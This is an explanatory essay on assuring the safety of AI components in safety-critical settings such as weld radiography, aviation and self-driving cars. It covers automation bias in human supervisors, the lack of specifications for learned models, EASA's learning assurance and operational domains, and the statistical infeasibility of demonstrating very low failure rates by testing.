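In fast-moving systems, the supervisor also needs time to take over. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control of an automated car after a non-emergency request. At 30 metres a second, the car would travel roughly 60 to 770 metres in that time. A safety driver in a test vehicle often receives no such request and has to notice the AI's mistake first.

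The fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 combined these weaknesses. The sensors detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, but the software kept changing its classification of her and gave the safety driver no useful warning. The driver, who was supposed to supervise the car and had full authority to brake, was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the driver's inattention and also criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent complacency among its drivers.

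### What the supervisor is really worth

Evidence of automation bias is not a reason to let the AI decide alone, because a supervisor whom the AI sways still catches some of its errors. In the chest X-ray experiment, the radiologists caught at least two-thirds of the cancers that the sham AI had called normal. In the weld example, the swayed radiographer cuts undetected defects from 10% to 6%, so removing that radiographer would increase them by two-thirds. A person may also notice problems that the AI was not built to detect, such as a fogged film or a label from the wrong weld.

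A safety case can give human supervision too much credit. If it claims that 2% of defects get through when the true figure is 6%, the plant has been running with three times as many undetected defects as its operator declared. Regulatory scales can give this credit almost automatically, as with Adelard's low risk rating for advisory systems. Adelard separately warns that human operators may be unable to recognise some failures, so their intervention can't be assumed.

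The developer of an AI that would replace the supervised arrangement would need 149 test defects with no misses if the baseline were the claimed miss rate of 2%, but only 49 if it were the actual rate of 6%. The actual rate is the fair baseline for judging whether the change would make the plant more dangerous than it is today. Holding the AI to a standard that the current arrangement has never met could keep out a system that would reduce missed defects.

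However, matching the current arrangement would not be enough in Britain, because the remaining risk would also have to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). If an improved AI missed only 6% of defects, having the same radiographer read every film would reduce that to 3.6%, even with the radiographer still swayed by the AI. To remove the radiographer, the operator would have to show that the cost of keeping them was grossly disproportionate to the benefit of finding those extra defects, which would be very hard for a weld in a reactor pressure vessel.

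The operator would also have to consider improving the supervision. Radiographers could record their own reading before they see the AI's. This would keep the AI from influencing that first reading, but both could still miss the same hard-to-detect defects. In Sossavi's study, telling second readers whether the first opinion came from an AI or a person raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%.

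Warnings can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians used ChatGPT's advice on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Physicians who also saw the system's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation scored 7.6 percentage points higher. However, the ratings came from three other language models, which may not err independently of ChatGPT, and a mistake that all the models shared would get a green rating.

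### What EASA and ONR expect beyond a person in the loop

EASA warns in its paper for Asia-Pacific authorities that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It asks for a clear and workable role, with training, defined responsibility, alerts, a means of override and a way to recover. It suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. It would have been useful to ask Uber the same question. The paper does not set a minimum catch rate, so an applicant could describe a sensible role without measuring how well people perform it.

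British nuclear regulation already limits, in one respect, how far a safety case can rely on people. ONR's Safety Assessment Principles expect safety systems to start automatically when a fault develops quickly, typically in less than 30 minutes, with no need for anyone to intervene. The rule predates the current interest in AI and reflects the view that people under pressure need time to understand what is happening.

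The most detailed expectations specific to AI come from Adelard's advice to ONR. Adelard says that supervision works only if the operator can recognise when to intervene and can bring the system to a safe state. It treats the handover between AI and operator as a hazard in its own right. It also warns that organisations often put a person in the loop as a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for errors they had little chance of understanding or even noticing.

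Adelard breaks the supervisor's job into steps: suspecting that something is wrong, confirming and explaining the error, stopping the harm, and preventing a repeat. Designers have to support each step, for example with logs that the operator can query and a way to return to a trusted earlier state. Operators need to understand how AI fails as well as how the plant works. In highly autonomous systems, people may only be able to review logs and trends afterwards, and Adelard suggests using a risk-benefit analysis in that case to decide whether to reduce the autonomy.

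Explanations from the AI give a human supervisor only limited help in checking its decisions. Adelard says current AI cannot meaningfully explain why it produced a particular output. Even when a system does offer reasons, they do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

Human factors specialists use established methods, called human reliability analysis, to estimate how often people will make mistakes when operating a system. Adelard points out that these methods depend on a detailed and accurate description of how the system behaves, with clear criteria for success and failure at each task. Engineers can write that description for a pressure alarm but usually not for a trained model. Without it, the developer cannot show how reliable the AI is, and the organization operating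 the system may be unable to calculate how much protection the supervisor provides.

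## The missing specification of correct behaviour

The safety case for an AI itself is also weaker without a detailed description of how the AI should behave. Engineers normally show that software is safe by comparing it with a specification, a written account of what it must do in every situation. Most learned components have no specification, and often nobody could write one.

### From a hazard to a line of code

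DO-178C in aviation and IEC 61508 in much of industry are the model standards for conventional software. Under both, engineers start from the hazards and work down to the code.

One hazard that a reactor protection system guards against is rising pressure bursting a pipe. Engineers therefore require the system to start shutting the reactor down within half a second once the pressure passes 160 bar (the numbers are illustrative). They divide this requirement into smaller ones, such as how often to read the sensors and what to do if one fails. A programmer writes code for each, including a line that compares the pressure with 160. Testers feed in readings just below, at and just above the limit and check the response.

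The engineers record every link in this chain, so the software is traceable. An assessor can trace a hazard to the line of code that controls it, or trace any line back to the reason it exists. Traceability is also why a few tests can be enough. The assessor can see that the code makes a single comparison, so if it responds correctly at 159 and 161 bar, there is little reason to doubt it at 140 or 180.

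DO-178C adds a check on the tests themselves. For the more critical software, testers run all the tests derived from the requirements and record which parts of the code ran. If a line never ran, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there.

None of this guarantees that the requirements are right. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in wind and heavy rain and touched down on one main landing gear leg first. The software would not raise the spoilers, the wing panels that help to slow the aircraft, until both main legs carried weight or the wheels were spinning fast enough, which took about nine seconds. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. The software had followed its specification. Because engineers had written the rule down, investigators could find the exact condition that delayed the braking.

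### Where the chain breaks

Some of the weld reader's requirements are written down in welding codes, which typically forbid cracks and limit the size of pores. But these limits apply to the metal, not to the image the AI receives. Conventional code would need a rule for which patterns of grey in the image are cracks, at any angle and exposure, and nobody knows how to write one. The requirement "detect a pedestrian" has the same problem, since a pedestrian may be a child in a costume, a man carrying a door or a woman half hidden behind a van.

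Developers therefore state the requirement in general terms and use labelled examples to specify the rest. Adelard expects the behaviour these examples specify to differ in places from what the designers intended. EASA likewise told the Asia-Pacific authorities that the usual flow of requirements may not fully describe a learned system's behaviour.

An assessor who traces the requirement "find unacceptable defects" down through the system reaches the data and then a large set of parameters that training adjusted together. No line of the model can be matched to the hazard of a missed crack in the way that one line can be matched to the 160 bar limit. The check on test coverage also loses its value, because a typical image classifier performs nearly the same sequence of multiplications and additions whatever the film shows. Testing a single film can therefore run almost all of the code while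 revealing very little about how the classifier will handle the next one.

Without a specification of correct behaviour, failures are also harder to define. Adelard points out that nobody can list every way the component might fail without being able to state the correct output for every input. Some tasks may have no single correct output, as when two experienced radiographers disagree about a borderline pore. An AI may also reach its goal in a way its developers did not expect, which observers can mistake for a malfunction.

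A fixed model normally makes the same mistake each time it reads the same film, as conventional software would. But engineers cannot describe which films cause mistakes, so Adelard considers it more practical to treat the failures as random. The safety case must then rely on an estimated failure rate instead of the usual demonstration that engineers have found and removed the faults. Faults are also hard to remove, because retraining to fix mistakes on one kind of film can change the model's answers on all the others.

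### Intended, specified and actual behaviour

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2020) describes a "semantic gap" between what people intend a system to do and what its specification requires. The paper attributes this gap to unpredictable surroundings, the complexity of the system and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. Learning creates a further gap, between the specification and what the system does.

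Both gaps contributed to the fatal Uber crash in Tempe. Uber intended its car to avoid people, but according to American accident investigators, the design made no allowance for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, as Elaine Herzberg did while pushing a bicycle. This was a gap between intention and specification. Each time the software reclassified her, it also ignored her earlier movements when it predicted her path. Better training might have made the classification more consistent, but it would not have added the missing requirement about where people cross.

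*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) calls the transfer of decisions from people to autonomous systems the most fundamental safety challenge. A person with a loosely defined goal, such as driving from York to London, fills in the details on the way, but an autonomous system has to settle the same details without a person's understanding of the world. The paper ranks machine learning second, though still very important.

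If correct behaviour has not been specified, replacing a neural network with hand-written code would solve only part of the problem. London's driverless Docklands Light Railway mostly avoids the specification problem because barriers restrict access to the tracks and signals control the other trains. Its engineers could therefore describe most of what a train would meet. Engineers cannot rely on such controls for a car on a public road or a robot among factory workers.

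### What people do without a written requirement

The requirement to find unacceptable defects leaves out much of what a radiographer does. If a film is too pale, the radiographer asks for another exposure. If a suspicious line follows the edge of the weld, a second X-ray from a different angle may show whether it is a crack. A radiographer who has heard that a contractor's welding rods got damp will examine that contractor's welds more closely.

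While the AI only advises, its developer can leave these jobs to the radiographer. Once the AI decides alone, the developer has to write a requirement for each one, collect data for it and test it, and any job that nobody thinks to list will no longer be done.

People also reject answers that make no sense. Weld radiographs carry lead letters that identify the weld, and a radiographer would dismiss a "crack" that the AI marked on one of these letters. People are much worse at catching plausible mistakes, as the experiments on automation bias found. But absurd outputs are the errors designers are least likely to have written a requirement against, because ruling them out seems too obvious to mention.

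### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA has one of the most detailed proposals for replacing the broken chain. Its 2024 concept paper introduces learning assurance, defined as planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The component must then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and work on data it has not seen before. The paper's use cases include finding damage in X-ray images during aircraft maintenance, which is similar to the weld reader's task.

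Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. Requirements run down the left side to the code, and tests run up the right side, each checking the requirement opposite. EASA adds a second V for learning, which turns the diagram into a W. Applied to the weld reader, the main steps are:

1. The developers describe how the plant will use the reader and in what conditions, and set requirements for the AI component and its data.
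2. They collect, label and prepare the films, and divide them into separate sets for training, validation and testing.
3. They choose a type of model and a training method, and train the model.
4. They test the trained model on films it has not seen and check that small disturbances, such as slight blur, do not upset it. This completes the first V.
5. They convert the model into the form that will run in service, for example by storing its parameters with fewer digits.
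6. They check that the converted model still behaves like the trained one, review the data and the learning process again, and verify the component against the requirements from the start.

The conversion is the easiest part to check because the trained model is an exact reference, so developers can run both versions on the same films and compare the outputs. The training has no reference beyond the data. The process can expose a batch of wrong labels, test films in the training set or a rounding error in the conversion. But if no one thought about repaired welds, every step could succeed and the reader could still fail on them.

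EASA acknowledges that current technology may not be able to meet some of its objectives. Aviation grades components from A (failure could be catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). Under the 2024 paper, EASA will initially accept no AI component at level A or B, because there is still no means of showing compliance with some of the hardest objectives at those levels. For models that learn from unlabelled data, it will accept only level D. The paper also covers only AI that works under human oversight. Learning assurance in this form therefore offers no route to approval for an AI that decides alone where a mistake could bring down an aircraft.

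### Data in place of requirements

If the data act as the specification, somebody has to check them as carefully as engineers check requirements. EASA asks developers to record where the data came from, how people labelled them, how accurate and detailed they are and how they are protected from corruption. It also asks that the data be complete, covering the whole declared domain, and representative of what the system will meet in service.

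These two aims can conflict. Suppose 5% of a plant's weld defects are in repaired welds, and the AI finds 95% of the defects in original welds but only 60% of those in repaired ones. On a representative test set, it would find about 93% of all defects and pass the 90% target, despite missing 40% of those in repaired welds. A test set with many more repaired welds would expose the weakness, but its overall score would no longer predict performance at the plant. The developer needs a separate result for each kind of weld and a reliable estimate of how common each kind is.

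When real data are scarce, EASA allows developers to add synthetic images and altered copies of real images, such as rotated or cropped versions. These help with variations that somebody has already thought of, but they cannot add a type of defect that nobody has imagined. A simulated crack may also lack the irregularities that make real cracks hard to see.

A wrong label in effect becomes a wrong requirement, and a test that uses the same labels cannot reveal it. If the radiographer in the earlier example, who misses 20% of defects, labels the data, one defect in five is labelled as sound metal. Training then teaches the AI to repeat the mistake, and when the AI correctly finds one of those defects, the test counts it as a false alarm. Using several radiographers helps less if they all miss the same faint marks. Cutting sample welds open gives far more accurate labels, but it destroys the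 welds and costs much more.

The test films also have to be independent of the training films. If one X-ray of a weld is used for training and another for testing, the test partly measures memorisation. EASA expects strict separation for the more critical components but may tolerate some overlap for the least critical.

### A declared domain in place of traceability

Developers who cannot trace an output to a rule can at least show that the system produced it under conditions they declared and tested. EASA calls this set of declared conditions a "proxy" for traceability, according to mefby's summary of Proposed Issue 03, the 2026 draft of EASA's concept paper.

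The 2024 paper describes the domain at two levels. The operational domain covers the whole system, and an operational design domain adds the detail needed for the AI component, such as the brightness, contrast and blur of a camera image. Each parameter has a range, which may depend on the value of another parameter. Experts review the list of parameters. Developers use the domain to decide what data to collect, and operators use it to monitor the AI's inputs in service.

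Writing the list is difficult. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, notes that EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to define these domains, and proposes a table-based format. A table makes it easier to check the parameters people have considered, but it helps much less in finding the ones they have overlooked.

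EASA also lets developers make the AI's domain narrower than the system's, covering only the conditions in which the model performs well enough. This states the model's limits honestly, but the plant still produces films outside that domain, and something else has to read them.

The weld reader can also fail inside its domain. Suppose the domain includes pipe walls from 10 to 40 millimetres thick, films from pale to dark, and original and repaired welds. The plant submits a pale film of a repaired weld in very thick pipe. If 5% of films show repairs, 10% show very thick pipe and 10% are pale, and these conditions are unrelated, all three occur together on one film in 2,000. A developer who collected 2,000 films at random would have a 37% chance of getting no such film.

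This film shows a crack along the edge of the repair. In the training films, a faint line in that position was nearly always the harmless outline where new metal meets old, so the AI clears the weld. Thickness, darkness and type of weld are all within their declared ranges, so a monitor that checks those ranges raises no alarm. A radiographer might have looked twice because the records mention a repair, but no radiographer reviews the film when the AI decides alone.

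The developer could look for such gaps by counting combinations of conditions. But if a domain has ten parameters, each divided into five bands, there are 15,000 possible combinations of three conditions and nearly ten million of all ten. No realistic collection would fill them all, so the developer has to argue that the model will behave sensibly in the empty ones. It may not, because according to Adelard a model's output can change unexpectedly between one tested input and the next.

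Counting is possible here only because someone listed repairs as a parameter. Otherwise, the developer could have collected data for every combination of parameters without including a repaired weld. The declared domain is therefore a much weaker link than traceability, which connects a hazard to the code that controls it. The domain only connects an output to conditions in which the AI has generally done well.

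### Explanations for investigators

EASA separates the explanations that users need during operation from those that developers, certifiers and accident investigators need. An AI that decides alone may have no user to read an explanation in time, so the second kind matters more. Developers, certifiers and investigators want to know which input features produced the output and where the model performs poorly, and they have days or months to find out.

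EASA also expects systems to record data for monitoring and investigation. With the original film and an unchanged model, an investigator can reproduce the mistake and experiment with it. For the repaired weld, the investigator could digitally move the crack away from the edge and see whether the AI then finds it. If it does, the developer has discovered a requirement that was missing from the data.

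Explanations can also expose such problems before an accident. In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from several hospitals. Pneumonia was much more common in the images from one hospital, and the networks could identify almost perfectly which hospital an image came from. Heat maps showed that they relied partly on metal markers that technicians had placed in the picture. A weld reader could learn a similar shortcut from the lead letters if most of the defective welds in its data came from one contractor.

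Explanations can also be misleading. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested methods meant to highlight the pixels behind a model's decision. With some methods, the highlighted areas barely changed when the researchers replaced the model's learned parameters with random ones, so a convincing picture from these methods is weak evidence of what the model learned.

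Even an accurate explanation is better at disproving a safety claim than at supporting one. If it shows that the AI cleared one film because of its lead letters, something is wrong, but finding that the AI judged a thousand films for good reasons doesn't show how it will judge the next unusual one.

### General-purpose models

A declared domain is hardest to write for a general-purpose model, such as a large language model that also accepts images. Its developer trained it for no particular task, and users can ask it almost anything.

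*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes declaring a domain for each use instead. The paper compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and argues that evaluating a general model on every conceivable task first would be unproductive. It concedes that existing domain descriptions, with parameters such as roads and weather, do not fit general AI, so somebody would have to develop new ones.

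EASA seems to be moving in a similar direction. According to its announcement, Proposed Issue 03 extends its guidance to more techniques, including reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. mefby reports that the draft covers systems built for specific jobs and excludes artificial general intelligence, which "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified". Large language models are within its scope, and mefby describes the draft as cautiously allowing off-the-shelf models, subject to strict limits on criticality and careful evaluation of performance. Broad training would then not rule a model out, provided the applicant declared a narrow and not too critical use.

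Declaring a narrow use restricts what people ask the model to do, but it does not restrict everything the model might produce. The purpose-built weld reader can only sort films into a few categories, whereas a language model that writes the inspection report could describe a weld that is not on the film or invent a measurement. Adelard says that developers cannot generally eliminate such plausible but false outputs, so the surrounding system has to catch them. A developer could prevent invented measurements by forcing the model to choose from a fixed list of answers, but the model could still confidently choose a wrong answer.

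The data requirements are even harder to meet. The company that builds the inspection system did not collect the model's training data and may never see them. It cannot trace their origin, check their labels or be sure that they did not include its test films. Using newly made films would solve the last problem, but the company still could not complete most of the first V.

General-purpose models have an advantage over narrow ones in that they have absorbed a great deal of ordinary knowledge, including much that no one would put in a specification. If the inspection records mention a repair, such a model might look along the edge of the repair, as a radiographer would, even if not required to. That could narrow the gap between intended and specified behaviour. To claim credit for this knowledge in a safety case, the developer would have to show how dependably the model applies it to weld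 films, including in situations that nobody thought to list.

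## Too little evidence about rare failures

A safety case needs more tests to demonstrate a lower failure rate. Showing that the weld reader meets its target of 90% detection takes few tests, but showing that the functions protecting people from the worst accidents are reliable enough would take far more tests than anyone can run.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose an AI fails on a proportion p of the cases it meets, independently each time. It gets one case right with probability 1 − p, and n cases in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A developer who wants to claim a failure rate below p needs a test that a worse system would rarely pass. At the usual 95% confidence, "rarely" means at most one time in 20, so n has to satisfy

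(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the developer needs about 3/p trials without a failure.

For the weld reader p is 0.1, so the rule gives 30, close to the exact figure of 29 used earlier (0.9²⁹ is 0.047).

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|
| Misses fewer than one weld defect in 10 | 29 defects |
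| Fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000 (the threshold of integrity level 4) | About 30,000 demands |
| Causes fewer deaths per mile than American drivers | 275 million miles |
| Fails catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours | About three billion hours, or 340,000 years for one aircraft |

As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, the 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It is not the chance that the AI is good enough. A developer who tested 20 models that all fell just short of the target could expect one of them to pass. This matters for machine learning because training another version of a model is often cheap.

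A test has to be longer if it allows any failures. One that allows a single failure needs about 4.7/p trials, and the developer has to choose it in advance. Suppose the weld reader misses one of its 29 defects and the developer then extends the test to 46 defects, the number needed for a test planned to allow one miss. A reader that finds exactly 90% of defects now has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from about 5% to 7%. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, warn against extending road tests of cars in this way.

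### The infeasibility results

The argument that testing cannot show that a system meets the most demanding reliability targets dates from 1993. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a computer with an allowed failure probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Engineers running one copy could expect to wait over a million years for its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they could still expect to wait 114 years.

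Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also asked whether engineers could estimate a program's reliability by extrapolating from the rate at which they find and fix bugs. They fitted a trend to data from an experimental program and found that engineers would have to fix 23 bugs before it was reliable enough, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They showed that an assessor who starts with no opinion and sees a system run for some period without failure should give it only even odds of surviving another period of the same length. To give even odds of a billion more hours, the assessor would need to have seen a billion hours without failure. Littlewood and Strigini did not consider the aviation target excessive.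 If one critical system just met the target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft carrying it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure over 30 years.

About 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles Americans drive. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to do this. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of just putting an upper limit on it, would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Waymo's driverless cars have since covered hundreds of millions of miles, but largely in commercial service, so most of that evidence came after the decision to deploy them. A few million miles would be enough to assess the much more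 common injuries and crashes, but a low crash rate does not by itself establish a low death rate.

None of these results is specific to AI. Conventional flight software has not passed a test of three billion hours either, and Littlewood and Strigini note that the billion-hour target excludes software faults. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they wrote that aviation authorities demand a very low failure probability, recognise that nobody can prove it, and certify the software by some other, insufficient method.

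The other method mostly follows the chain from hazard to code, with reviews and tests at each link. It can support the belief that a program contains no dangerous faults, and a program without faults has no failure rate to measure. Littlewood and Strigini think assessors should state how likely they think it is that a program has no such faults. For a short reactor shutdown program, that probability may be high. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), nobody can expect driving software that relies on machine learning to be fault-free. A learned component therefore needs statistical evidence more than conventional software does, although that evidence is equally hard to collect for both.

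The point beyond which testing becomes impossible depends on the system and the budget, as Littlewood and Strigini argued. They complained in 2011 that people kept attributing a universal limit to them, often a failure probability of one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing of software at level 4, while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

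### Finding enough defects

Butler and Finelli identified an exception for systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing it against even the one-in-a-billion target takes only 16 days. The weld reader is similar, since it could read 30,000 radiographs in under an hour. But someone would first have to find 30,000 radiographs of real defects and establish the right answer for each.

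In the earlier illustration, a plant's 1,000 films contain 20 actionable defects. At that rate, collecting 29 defects would take 1,450 films, and collecting 30,000 would take 1.5 million films, the total from 1,500 such plants.

The defects in an archive are also a biased sample, because it contains only those that somebody found. The faintest cracks may be missing, in which case the test will overstate the performance of any AI that overlooks them. Welders can make faulty welds on purpose, and ONR suggests considering data from other applications or synthetic images. The developer then has to show that these defects are as hard to see as those that will occur in the plant.

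### Why a supervised AI needs fewer tests

An independent radiographer reduces the number of test defects the developer needs, and the reduction matters most when the target is strict. If a plant can tolerate only one missed defect in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 test defects for an AI that reads alone. With a radiographer who misses one defect in 100, the two miss rates multiply and the developer needs only about 300. The number falls in proportion to the radiographer's miss rate, so even a mediocre radiographer makes the test much smaller.

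Checking the independence directly would again eliminate the saving, because an AI that misses one defect in 100 has to be tested on 30,000 defects to produce 300 misses for the radiographer to catch. Butler and Finelli found the same difficulty with redundant programs. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours might fail together once in ten million hours. That would be 1,000 times more often than independence predicts, but a century of testing would probably not produce a single joint failure.

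An assessor can still judge that an AI and its human supervisor fail independently, on the grounds that people and AI work differently. The mammogram data discussed earlier suggest that this is optimistic. But this judgment makes a safety case practical for a supervised AI, and an assessor can't make it for an AI that decides alone.

### When tests count for less than they seem

The zero-failure rule applies only to the population that the test cases came from. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure describes a system in a particular environment, and in 1993 they knew of no way to convert a figure for one environment into a figure for another. Suppose the weld reader finds all 299 test defects, which supports a miss rate below 1%, but 2% of the plant's defects are of a kind missing from the test collection. If the reader misses all of those, its overall miss rate could be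 nearly 3%. Testing it on another 10,000 defects from the same collection would not reveal the problem. The developer would have to separately estimate the chance of meeting unfamiliar defects, and Adelard says the likelihood of failures on unfamiliar inputs may be very difficult to quantify.

The rule also assumes that trials are independent. A set of 300 radiographs may show only 30 defects, each from ten angles. If the reader finds each defect either in all ten images or in none, the developer has run only 30 independent trials and can claim a miss rate below about 10%, rather than 1%. Self-driving cars raise the same problem because they make many decisions a second about one scene. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) treat independence between successive decisions as an approximation at best,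 and recommend checking how much a claim depends on that assumption.

Updates are a larger problem for learned systems than for most conventional ones, because a test record is evidence about one set of parameters and retraining replaces them. The statistical count therefore starts again after each update, whatever the law requires. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the system for a long time afterwards. If an operator retrains the weld reader every year and confirms 50 defects in that time, each version's service record cannot support a claimed miss rate below about 6%, even if the reader finds all 50.

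The developer therefore has to choose between correcting a known fault and keeping the evidence. Running the new version on the old test films helps only if the developer didn't use those films to decide what to correct. A developer who studies the misses, retrains the model and tests it on the same films has in effect used the test films as training data.

Statisticians have looked for ways to use some of a system's record from before a change as evidence about the changed system. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that does this by assuming the change is an improvement. An engineer may be able to justify that assumption for a change to one line of code, but for a retrained network it is close to what the new test was supposed to establish.

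### Simulation and deliberately difficult tests

Simulation makes it easy to generate many test cases. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, but observed that the main doubt then concerns the simulator and the "oracle", the mechanism that decides whether each output was right. A program that draws artificial cracks onto clean radiographs has a perfect oracle, because it records where it put each crack. But a million such films may still leave out the unfamiliar 2% of cases at the plant if the program's designers didn't think to include them.

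In scenario testing, engineers choose situations, such as a child running out from behind a parked van, and vary details like speed and light. This is a good way to find faults, but to turn the results into a failure rate, engineers also need to know how often each situation occurs on the road and whether they have left out any that matter.

Importance sampling corrects for an unrepresentative mix of tests. Suppose the weld reader is less accurate on very thick pipe, which accounts for 1% of defects. The developer takes half of the test defects from thick pipe and counts each miss there as 0.02 of a miss (0.01/0.5). The test then contains 50 times as many thick-pipe defects as a random sample of the same size, and the estimated miss rate is still correct on average. However, the developer has to know in advance where the reader is less accurate and how common those conditions are. An unsuspected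 weakness elsewhere becomes harder to find, because the test contains only about half as many defects from other pipe.

Engineers can also divide a rare failure into more common steps. For example, a car's emergency braking system brakes needlessly only after it wrongly predicts a collision. If wrong predictions are much more frequent than needless braking, engineers can measure the rate of wrong predictions sooner and multiply it by the share that leads to braking to get the rate of needless braking. They can estimate that share from recordings made with an earlier model of car, but only if they can show that the new car makes wrong predictions in similar circumstances.

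Betschinske and colleagues reviewed these and other ways to shorten road tests. They found several promising, but all had substantial shortcomings, such as missing steps, and none could fully replace driving on real roads. They also found no published attempt to calculate how much road driving a deliberately difficult route would save.

### Starting from earlier evidence

Bayesian statistics let an assessor combine test results with what was already known. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in. Few assessors could justify a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference, which *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* applies to cars, requires only a partial one, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below a given figure. Infinitely many priors fit such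 a statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

Suppose the claim is that an AI fails less than once in 10,000 trials, and the assessor is already 80% confident that it fails no more than once in 100,000. The most pessimistic prior assigns 80% probability to a failure rate of exactly one in 100,000 and the remaining 20% to a rate just above one in 10,000, where an unacceptable system has the best chance of passing.

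The developer now runs 10,000 trials without a failure. An AI that fails once in 100,000 trials would manage this with probability 0.905, and one that fails once in 10,000 with probability 0.368. The assessor's confidence in the claim becomes

(0.8 × 0.905) / (0.8 × 0.905 + 0.2 × 0.368) = 0.91

About 17,300 trials without failure would raise the assessor's confidence to 95%, compared with 30,000 under the zero-failure rule. An assessor who started at 90% would need about 8,300 trials, and one who started at 50% would need about 32,700. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that the method can make road testing feasible if confidence is already relatively high. But one failure in the 10,000 trials would leave the assessor less than 50% confident.

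The initial 80% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded in all n of its projects so far. With no other information, an assessor should expect the next project to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), so three successes out of three would give 80%. But success means a failure rate of no more than one in 100,000, and showing that for each of the three earlier systems would have taken about 300,000 trials per system.

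Betschinske and colleagues found no standard method for turning experience with earlier vehicles into a prior. Until there is one, they recommend a prior that doesn't favour any failure rate over another, which again gives the zero-failure rule.

Salako and Muhammad found that logs showing when a system failed, but not how, can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when an assessor tries to use them conservatively. For the weld reader, such a log might contain four errors without recording which were false alarms and which were missed cracks.

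### Proofs about neural networks

A mathematical proof could avoid the counting problem, because it covers every input in a range at once. In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved properties of small neural networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. One property was that the network would not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching.

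Verification tools have since become much more powerful. By 2025, the tasks in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for such tools, included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. But the property checked for image classifiers is usually local robustness, which means that no pixel change below a set size can alter the classifier's answer for a given image.

For the weld reader, such a proof might show that brightness changes of up to 1% would never make it miss one particular crack. The proof would not cover another crack, whose image differs from the first by much more than that. To prove that the reader finds every crack, someone would first have to define mathematically what a crack looks like on film. Nobody has been able to write that specification, and better tools would not supply it. The collision-avoidance network was easier because a few physical quantities describe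 the situation, so engineers could state what they wanted.

Littlewood and Strigini objected more generally in 1993 that a proof concerns a formal description of a system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. For example, the collision-avoidance proof does not rule out a collision if a sensor reports the wrong distance.

### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the AI receives real inputs and the operator records its outputs, but nobody acts on them. The weld reader could read every film at a plant while radiographers worked as before. This would test the reader on films the plant really produces without putting anyone at greater risk. The operator could also store the films and run each new version of the reader on all of them, which would recover some of the evidence lost in an update.

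The weakness is again that the right answer is hard to establish. Suppose a plant has 100 defects. The AI misses ten and the radiographer misses 20, including four of the ten that the AI missed. Even if experts settle every disagreement correctly, nobody learns of the four that both missed. The record contains 96 defects, of which the AI missed six, so its miss rate appears to be about 6% instead of 10%. Cutting open a sample of the welds that both had cleared would correct the estimate, but this is expensive. Defects also remain scarce under shadow operation. The plant in the earlier illustration, with 20 defects, would not supply even the 29 that the basic target requires.

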